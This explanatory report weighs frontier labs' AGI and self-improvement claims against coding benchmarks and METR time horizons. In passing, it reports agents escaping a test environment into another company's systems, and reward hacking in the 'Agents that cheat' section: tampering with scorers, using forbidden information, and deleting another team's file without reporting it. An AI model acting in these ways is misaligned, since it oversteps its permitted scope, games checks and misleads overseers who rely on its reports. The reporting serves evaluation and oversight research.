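# AI labs' claims about near-term AGI and self-improving AI, compared with measured progress in coding

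## What the labs claim, and how the claims can be tested

A few companies, known as "frontier labs", train the world's most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. Their leaders say publicly that artificial general intelligence is close, that AI now makes in months the progress that once took years, and that AI systems have begun to build their own successors. Outsiders can already check part of this, mostly by measuring what AI can do in computer programming.

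Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though people set the threshold differently. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems designing and building more capable successors, which then do the same; "full" RSI requires no human work. A coding agent is a language model with tools to read, write and run code over many steps without a person directing each one. Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

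### The claims as they stood in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its co-founder Greg Brockman declared, "Welcome to the AGI era." Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less definite twelve days later. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), the interviewer offered a working definition of AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically viable work. Altman accepted it, noted that many people use very different definitions, and dismissed the question of whether AI has reached AGI. He said only that the world is "at a point on the curve with great potential and real risk."

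Altman has made bolder statements and then qualified them. Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reports that he told Forbes "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it," and a few days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one." He conceded that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, 龙's Chinese account of a July 2026 podcast interview, reports that Altman considered AGI very near and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 close to the threshold. He added that he was perhaps too confident about the upcoming models.

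In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says he expects, based on internal results, that "this speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement." He thinks the systems of the next few years will increasingly drive their own development, but he doesn't specify an endpoint. He has little use for a human-level threshold because he regards machine intelligence as a different thing from human intelligence. He argues that to become very useful or very dangerous, an AI needs to surpass people in enough abilities, and that it can do so while still lacking others.

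In *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI said it was on course for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "The Adolescence of Technology" on January 26, 2026. In Semafor's summary, powerful AI could be two years away, and on current trends AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything." That is a much higher bar than the one Altman accepted. Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark speaks mainly about pace. "AI progress is going to speed up in coming years," he told Axios in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*. The interview accompanied *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with his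 colleague Marina Favaro and Anthropic published in June 2026. Favaro and Clark define RSI strictly, as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor," and write, "We are not there yet."

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been more guarded. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he gave roughly even odds of AGI by the end of the decade, using a demanding definition of AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. Musk describes self-improvement as already under way. In March 2026 he said of the development of xAI's Grok models that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop." The remark appears alongside the other labs' statements in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

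In the ABC News piece, Associated Press reporters found that the companies do not agree on what RSI is. Some count any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job alone. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the reporters that RSI in the loose sense has gone on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have RSI in the strict sense. OpenAI says that its people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. A claim that a lab "has begun RSI" may therefore describe a long-standing practice or a major new development, depending on the speaker's definition.

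### How the talk moved from AGI to RSI

Around the start of 2026, the industry seemed to be dropping the term AGI. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* gave several examples. Altman had said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term." Amodei had "always disliked" it, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, thought it outdated. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, did not expect anyone to meet his company's contractual definition of AGI soon. Gizmodo's explanation was that large language models cannot reach AGI and that the companies had started to realize this. Brockman's announcement later in the year fits that explanation poorly, because OpenAI returned to the term once it had a model it thought the term fit.

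The idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI) dates back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and soon surpass people. The June essay by Favaro and Clark made it a slogan. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the phrase took over social media within days. OpenAI wrote that it too saw early signs of RSI in its systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab. When OpenAI published its two pieces on September 6, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote of RSI, "I think it's their new AGI," and noted that one of the pieces did not spell out the acronym.

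Observers could no longer agree on whether AGI had arrived. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, even sympathetic experts disagree widely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because a user could ask them for an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term early, would expect a truly intelligent system to learn from far less text than today's models consume. Ben Goertzel, another early user of the term, has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. RSI is easier to measure because it is a process with parts that a company can count, such as the share of its code that AI writes or the number of experiments that each researcher runs. However, the labs hold nearly all of those counts, whereas anyone with a subscription can try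 a released model and judge whether it deserves to be called general.

### Nearness, speed and cause

The claims that AGI is near, that progress is speeding up, and that AI is causing the speed-up are logically independent, though public argument often treats them as one. Evidence for one can have no bearing on the others.

Steady progress could still reach AGI soon if the remaining distance is short, and accelerating progress could leave it far off if the fast-improving skills are not the ones that are missing. Favaro and Clark describe a gap of this sort in Claude, Anthropic's model, which they say can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in choosing which goals to pursue. They admit that nobody knows whether present training methods can close the gap, but argue that it may matter less than it seems because most progress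 in AI comes from routine cycles of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

How near AGI is also depends on the milestone, so two forecasters can name the same year and expect very different things to happen in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates several milestones that people lump together as "timelines," including an AI that can take over AI research and nothing else, an AI that could do all white-collar work, effects in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and expects very rapid progress, also cautions that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment. It begins gradually, as people do less of the work and the pace picks up.

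Cause is the hardest of the three to establish. If a lab's models improve faster in the year its researchers start using coding agents all day, the agents may be responsible, but the lab has probably also bought far more computing power. Pachocki himself sees progress in the field as the product of increasing computation, with new algorithms discovered along the way. OpenAI reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026 as use of its coding agent spread, but notes that its available compute had also grown substantially. It also expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because research has many other bottlenecks.

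Heavy use of AI may not speed up development at all if agents write code faster than people can review it. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck there. In response to the June essay, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, similarly argued that shortages of data and computing power are obstacles to turning today's coding agents into systems that improve themselves.

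### Why so much of the argument is about code

Critics and labs both use programming as evidence, partly because code is easy to grade. In SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, a model gets the code of a real open-source project and a real bug report, and has to fix the bug. Researchers then run the project's own tests to check whether the fix works, so nobody has to judge the quality of the answer. They can repeat the exercise with every new model. Comparable tests for legal advice or management would need panels of experts, who would disagree with one another.

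The other reason is that AI research consists largely of programming and running experiments through programs. OpenAI lists the steps by which a new idea reaches one of its main models: researchers design the improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs during training, and merge what works into a core training run. If AI is to speed up its own development, the effect should show first in coding.

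Both reasons also limit what coding can prove. Pachocki writes that current training methods improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Programming is among the easiest kinds of skilled work to measure, so progress there probably overstates progress across intellectual work as a whole, which is what claims about AGI concern. Coding results bear more directly on claims about RSI, because RSI requires programming skill. But they test the ability to carry out research much better than the ability to choose what to research. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what its agents produced.

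### Turning "months, not years" into tests

The claim that AI progress now takes months instead of years circulates mostly in paraphrase. The closest first-hand version is in the essay by Favaro and Clark, who write that the length of task AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously. The underlying measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%.

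This gives the slogan a precise meaning. If a time horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it stands at

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ · 2^(*t*/*d*).

The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. The present rate of progress divided by the earlier one is an acceleration factor, which equals the ratio of the two doubling times, 7/4 or 1.75.

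In this formula, a constant doubling time still produces larger and larger absolute gains: the horizon takes as long to grow from one hour to two as from sixteen hours to thirty-two. People often mistake these larger gains for acceleration, although the doubling rate has not changed. A shorter doubling time is therefore the first sign of acceleration to look for, because longer horizons alone are not evidence of it.

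The examples in the June essay show how easy it is to misread such a series. Favaro and Clark cite three Anthropic models, each a year apart. The first, from March 2024, managed tasks of about four minutes, the second an hour and a half, and the third twelve hours. The horizon grew more than 22-fold in the first year, doubling about every 2.7 months, and eightfold in the second, doubling every four months. Growth slowed across these three models, but three models from one company are far too few to show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. The case for acceleration has to rest on METR's wider series.

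An earlier attempt at the same test found a modest speedup. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record, which made progress perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate. The post argued that very fast progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, and no model had come near that.

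The second test is whether **a capability index** has started rising faster. Such an index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The main one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. An analyst plots the best score to date against time, fits one line to an earlier period and another to a later one, and compares the slopes. The index covers more than software, so it can show whether a faster pace in coding has spread to other skills. If the doubling time shortens while the index keeps its old slope, the speed-up is probably confined to coding. The index's points have no natural unit, so whether a slope has doubled depends partly on how the statisticians built the scale. The result can also change with the date chosen to divide the two periods.

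The third test is whether **milestones arrive on or before their dates**. Favaro and Clark wrote that AI might handle tasks of several days in 2026 and tasks of several weeks in 2027. Amodei's two years end in early 2028, as does OpenAI's schedule for an automated researcher. This test needs a fixed definition of each milestone and preferably a judge from outside the company. OpenAI relied on its own measurements when it announced that it had met an earlier goal, an automated "research intern." Meeting a date is better evidence of accurate forecasting than of faster progress, because the forecast may already have assumed acceleration. Milestones that come early are better evidence that something has changed. Altman told Fortune that he had not expected AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, as soon as an unreleased OpenAI system did.

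Shorter doubling times and a steeper index would support the claim that progress is speeding up. Milestones help show how near AGI is only if they resemble AGI. None of the three tests can identify a cause. That requires evidence on how much faster people work with AI and how much that extra speed improves the models.

### Reasons to discount the leaders, and reasons to listen

The people who make these claims profit when others believe them. A frontier lab has to pay for computing power well before the revenue comes in, and Altman has said that in early 2025 OpenAI worried about whether its income would keep up with the capacity it was buying. Such a lab raises money on the expected value of models that do not exist yet, and that expectation also sets the price at which the lab or its employees can sell shares. The claims also help with recruitment, since researchers who could work anywhere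 tend to pick the lab that seems likely to reach AGI first. Amodei wrote in January that "there is so much money to be made with AI" that civilization will struggle to restrain it, in a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called his bleakest. He meant this as a general warning, and it also applies to his own company, Anthropic.

Observers quickly noticed the commercial side of the June essay. The analyst Michael Spencer pointed out that the latest very large seed rounds (the first investments in new companies) had gone to start-ups working on self-improvement. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, saw in the essay "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs." Mollick's reading seems right, but a group can sincerely believe something false, particularly when its members work together, hold the same theory of progress and have a stake in the outcome.

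On the other hand, lab leaders know things that the public does not. They see models before release and can try them on work that no benchmark covers. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, which it had not released, could find security flaws that had sat in widely used software for nearly two decades (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's spending records give a rough idea of how long this head start is. The median researcher's daily use of AI rose steeply from late July 2026, and Willison's best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model that the public would receive in September as Astra. A lead of that length makes lab leaders credible about the next few months, but it gives them much less of an advantage in predicting what will exist in two years, which is the range of most claims about AGI.

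Anyone who calls these claims marketing also has to explain why several of the people making them have asked for restraint. In the same essay as his forecast, Pachocki writes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI to act as people intend.) He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. A week later, several heads of AI companies joined a public call to slow the pace, the Associated Press reported. Amodei, Clark and Pachocki had already signed a letter in July. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the letter asked only for government help in developing the means to pace AI later if the need arose, not for a pause.

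Someone who only wanted to sell shares would have little reason to tell buyers that development of the product may need to stop. But a warning that a technology could escape human control also advertises its power, and DeepLearning.AI's writers called such fears "at best unrealistic and at worst self-serving." Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and it argues that stopping alone would mostly change who is in front. That may well be true, but as long as nobody else agrees, the company can hold this position for years without giving anything up.

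Voluntary restraint is better evidence of a lab's sincerity, and the record here is mixed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks after its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Computing power for that type of training fell sharply. In August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra, and the computing power for Astra-class models dropped by 59% within a week. Other models received about 85% of the computing power Astra lost, so OpenAI's total for that type of training hardly changed.

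## Scores on fixed sets of coding problems

Labs usually report coding benchmark scores when they launch a model. From 2024 to early 2026, the standard benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a selection of problems from the original SWE-bench.

### How SWE-bench grades a bug fix

*SWE-bench* (2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each problem pairs a bug report or request with the change the project's programmers made in response.

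OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a short example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A user had reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line of text. An AI system tackles the problem as follows:

1. The model receives the text of the report and Django's code as it stood before the fix. It sees neither the human solution nor the tests.
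2. It looks for the cause. Django compares each username with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which permits letters, digits and a few symbols. In Python, the final `$` matches the end of the text but also the spot just before a closing newline, so a name with a stray newline gets through.
3. It writes a patch, meaning a set of edits to the code. The human fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, in two places in one file.
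4. The grading software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and passes once the bug is gone. For this bug, such a test submits a name with a newline at the end and expects Django to refuse it. The other group passed before the change and has to pass afterwards too, which catches patches that break something else.

The model gets credit only if its patch passes every test, and a clumsy patch that passes counts as much as a good one. METR asked maintainers to review patches that had passed, and they would have rejected many of them.

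### From 2% to 95%

In October 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, or about 45. Some of the failures were due to flaws in the problems, such as tests that accepted only one of several reasonable fixes and reports that left out things the tests required. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each problem, and in August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

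The best score on the Verified set rose from 74.9% in August 2025 to 80.9% six months later, then rose faster. Digital Applied (2026), a website that compiled the leaderboards on June 16, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 82.6%. CodingFleet, a company that sells access to AI models, gives Fable 5 93.9%. By these figures, Fable 5 left only 25 or 30 of the 500 problems unsolved. The set had reached saturation, meaning the best systems scored too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them.

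### Why percentage points mislead near the ceiling

No score can pass 100%, so even models that improve at a steady rate will produce a curve that flattens. A common correction is to convert each score *p* into log-odds:

*L*(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The fraction inside the brackets is the odds, the number of successes per failure. A model that scores 80% has four successes per failure, and one that scores 90% has nine, so the second model's odds are 2.25 times as high. A score of 50% has odds of 1, and multiplying those by 2.25 gives a score of about 69%. On this scale, a rise from 80% to 90% is therefore the same size as a rise from 50% to about 69%, because both increase the log-odds by 0.81.

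Scores on the Verified set rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, then from 80.9% to 95.0% in about four. The first gain added 0.35 to the log-odds and the second added 1.50. The second gain is therefore a little more than twice the first in percentage points, but more than four times the first in log-odds. Taken at face value, these scores show progress speeding up sharply in the spring of 2026.

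There are two problems with reading log-odds literally. They magnify small errors near the ceiling just as they magnify small gains, so the 1.1-point difference between the two published scores for Fable 5 is as large in log-odds as the difference between 50% and 55%. The formula also assumes that a perfect programmer would score 100%, which is probably false on SWE-bench Verified.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

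OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 Verified problems, choosing those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details the report never mentioned. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the human programmer happened to choose, so a patch that gives an equivalent function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior the report didn't describe. One problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes a single bug, but its tests cover three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

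These rates do not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI deliberately picked problems that models tended to fail. A model that solved all 418 other problems and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%, which suggests a realistic ceiling. To score 95%, a model has to pass 475 problems, including at least 57 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly. A strong model might guess some of the unstated requirements from the style of the surrounding code, but it seems very unlikely to guess enough to pass 57 of these problems.

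Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, is a likelier explanation for much of this. It is hard to avoid because SWE-bench draws on public code that many AI developers train on. OpenAI first noticed it in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

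OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each problem, over up to 15 turns, to see what they had memorized. All three could reproduce fixes or exact wording for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the report and the fix for the Django username problem, including line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number.

OpenAI competes with the companies whose models it questioned, but it presented evidence against its own models first, which makes the audit more believable. The audit shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the Verified set and urged other developers to do the same. Fable 5's 95% score came about four months later, so it is weak evidence of a leap in skill.

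OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but later dropped that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review found 200 broken tasks, and a human review with five engineers per task found 249. Some faults make correct work fail, while others let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged that the tests checked too little to catch an incomplete fix in 9.4% of the tasks. Because the faults inflate some scores and deflate others, subtracting 30% from the total would not correct it.

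OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, and the leading labs seem to have stopped using it. According to Morph, a vendor that tracks the leaderboards, neither OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 had an entry in mid-September 2026. The latest top score was therefore still the 80.3% that CodingFleet credits to Fable 5 in June.

### The harder tests in use now

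Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. An agent gets a task, a time limit and a computer that it operates by typing commands. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, describes 89 tasks, each with its own computing environment, a human-written solution and tests of the result. The best agents scored under 65% when the researchers wrote the paper. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* shows the top score rising from 64.9% in October 2025 to 82.0% in April 2026.

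Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version, was saturated within months. On October 1, 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed seven models between 83.2% and 87.6% and labeled the benchmark as archived. Vals AI measured Fable 5.1 at 85.0%, whereas Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists the same model at 91.4%. In log-odds, this gap is as large as the one between 50% and 65%.

The software that connects a model to the computer can account for gaps of this kind. On the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with OpenAI's own agent program and 78.2% with Terminus 2, the benchmark team's program. A lab that improves its agent software can gain about five points without changing the model. Users still benefit, but such a gain is weak evidence about whether models themselves are improving faster.

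Version 3.0 extended the test to 74 tasks in seven domains, whose outputs include code, chip designs, formal proofs and musical scores. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 34.4%. Version 4.0 made repairs and lengthened the time limits, and by September OpenAI was featuring it in the launch of GPT-6 Astra. In the newest results from Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, leads Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by two points and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by three.

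Two other tests from the autumn of 2026 come closer to a programmer's job. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) measures whether a project's maintainers could accept the code. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and set the grading criteria. Some criteria are essential, and a solution that misses any of these gets zero. The instructions are deliberately informal, so an agent that fixes the reported bug but ignores the same bug in neighboring code can lose marks. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and has a commercial interest in how people see the field, though every model does poorly on the test, so the results are not good advertising.

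Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from private companies, which greatly reduces the risk of contamination. But it has only ten tasks, so the results on a single task can change a model's score by as much as ten points.

| Test | Best score | Model | When (2026) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.0% | Claude Fable 5 | June | Digital Applied |
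| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | Claude Fable 5 | June | CodingFleet |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67.2% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November or later | Artificial Analysis |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% | Claude Opus 5.5 | October | Cognition |
| Real-SWE | 38.8% | Claude Fable 5.1 | September | Specific Labs |

AI systems score lowest on problems where the instructions leave out the most detail or the code is private. This fits the view that scores on public, fully specified problems overstate what AI systems can do. Difficulty could also explain the low scores, since people who build new tests look for tasks that current models fail.

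### Agents that cheat

Reward hacking means passing a task's automatic check without doing the task as intended. The US standards agency NIST reviewed records of AI agents and found that some had solved problems using information they were not supposed to have, including on SWE-bench Verified. NIST cautions that its detection method may have missed cases. Terminal-Bench's developers now run a deliberately cheating agent on each proposed task before accepting it, and they run the checks on a separate system that the agent cannot tamper with.

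The best comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan published at the start of December 2026. The company gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

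GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Rates ranged from 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models and from 16.6% to 44.1% for four models with downloadable weights. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide. The rate for Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the models with the lowest rates therefore means little, but the gap between them and the models with the highest rates is far too large to be chance.

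Models with similar benchmark scores can differ widely in how often they cheat. Vals AI measured Gemini 3.8 Flash at 81.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, only six points behind Opus 5.5, but the Gemini model cheated about fifteen times as often in Gray Swan's scenarios. Nobody can use Gray Swan's rates to correct scores on other tests, since the opportunities to cheat differ. The rates are still a good reason to doubt that two models with similar scores are equally useful.

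Cheating may even lead people to underestimate the pace of progress. If older models owed more of their scores to cheating, real ability has grown faster than the scores. Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, against 4.1% for its successor, and Google's rates fell steeply between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar drop in how often models exceeded their authorized scope on a test with difficult or impossible tasks, from 48% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol to never for GPT-6 Astra.

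### How each new test breaks the record

The best Terminal-Bench score climbed into the eighties, fell to 34% with version 3.0 and then doubled with version 4.0. It fell because the tasks got harder. Part of the rebound is real improvement, but Terminal-Bench also raised the time limit to eight hours, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because all the latest models solved them every time. The team's rules require rerunning every model after changes like these.

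Analysts need models with scores on both tests to join an old curve to a new one. The team ran several models on versions 2.1 and 3.0, and the last column of the table shows the drop in each model's score, converted to log-odds.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 2.6 |
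| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 2.9 |

Version 3.0 lowered some models' scores by up to 0.6 more than others', and Grok 4.5 fell from just above Opus 4.8 to below it. An analyst who joins the two versions' curves using Fable 5's scores will therefore get a different history from one who uses GPT-5.6 Luna's. The two histories differ by about two-thirds of the gain that the best agents made on version 2.0 between October 2025 and April 2026. FrontierCode has the same problem. Between versions 1.1 and 2.0, Opus 5.5 lost nine points and Kimi K3 lost more than 26. Indices that combine many benchmarks use statistical methods to try to link scores across such breaks.

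The scores leave no serious doubt that AI has quickly become much better at programming since 2023. Faulty tests and contamination cannot explain a rise from 2% to above 80%, or the fact that new tests written to be too hard for current models are saturated within a year. Whether the pace has increased is less clear. From August 2025 to June 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by about 0.19 in log-odds per month, while the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by about 0.32 per month over much the same period. The two tests grade the same kind of work in the same way, yet the second rate is roughly 1.75 times the first. This ratio comes entirely from the choice of test, and it is as large as the acceleration factor implied by the doubling times that Favaro and Clark cite.

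## METR's measure of how long a software task AI can finish

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in human working time, so that the record of progress would not restart with each new benchmark. This measure, called the time horizon, puts GPT-2, which in 2019 could do tasks that take people about two seconds, on the same scale as models that can do tasks that take a full working day. METR, where the researchers did the work, has since extended the series to newer models.

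### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven are machine learning research problems, which the team rated at eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a trading-strategy testing program run 30 times faster without losing any of its functions.

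The team hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The team estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no usable timings.

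Each model then tries each task about eight times, with tools that let it run commands, and an automatic check marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task produces a score, the team sets the pass mark at the level a person would reach. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% for very short tasks toward zero for very long ones. If *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, the curve is

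ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*(ln *h* − ln *t*).

The left side is the log-odds of success, the same quantity that corrects benchmark scores near the ceiling. The number *h* is the 50% horizon, because the right side is zero when *t* equals *h*, which makes success and failure equally likely. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

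*t*ₚ = *h* · (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

A model with *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 1 has odds of success equal to 2 divided by the task's length in hours. On a half-hour task the odds are four to one, a success rate of 80%, so the model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes. On an eight-hour task the odds are one to four, a success rate of 20%. If the curve is shallower, with *β* = 0.6, the 50% horizon stays at two hours but the 80% horizon drops to about 12 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

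The researchers estimate the margin of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. They then plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and calculate the doubling time from the slope of the best-fitting straight line. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the researchers don't use release dates to estimate the horizons. The method therefore does not build in the exponential growth that the chart shows.

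### What a two-hour horizon means

The hours in METR's time horizon describe how difficult a task is for a person. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that tabulates the results, makes a common mistake when it introduces the horizon as a measure of how long an AI system can work independently. An agent could work for many hours without solving anything. On the tasks they do complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organization posts new measurements.

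A 50% success rate averages over tasks with very different results. METR first measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether such a model can finish a two-hour task therefore depends mostly on the task. METR also counts only work that people can't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task.

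METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who know the field but not the particular project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much familiarity with the project matters on a small set of issues in METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

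Horizons also vary widely between fields. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. The note, written by a lead author on the 2025 paper, puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. An AI can therefore have a long horizon in software and a very short one in other work that an AGI would have to do.

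### Doubling times of seven, four and three months

The 2025 paper put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. In January 2026 came a revision, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, with 228 tasks. The organization had added 73, removed 15 and changed the definition or the estimated length of 53 others. It measured 14 models again and compared the old and new doubling times over three periods:

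| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR did not run them on the new tasks.

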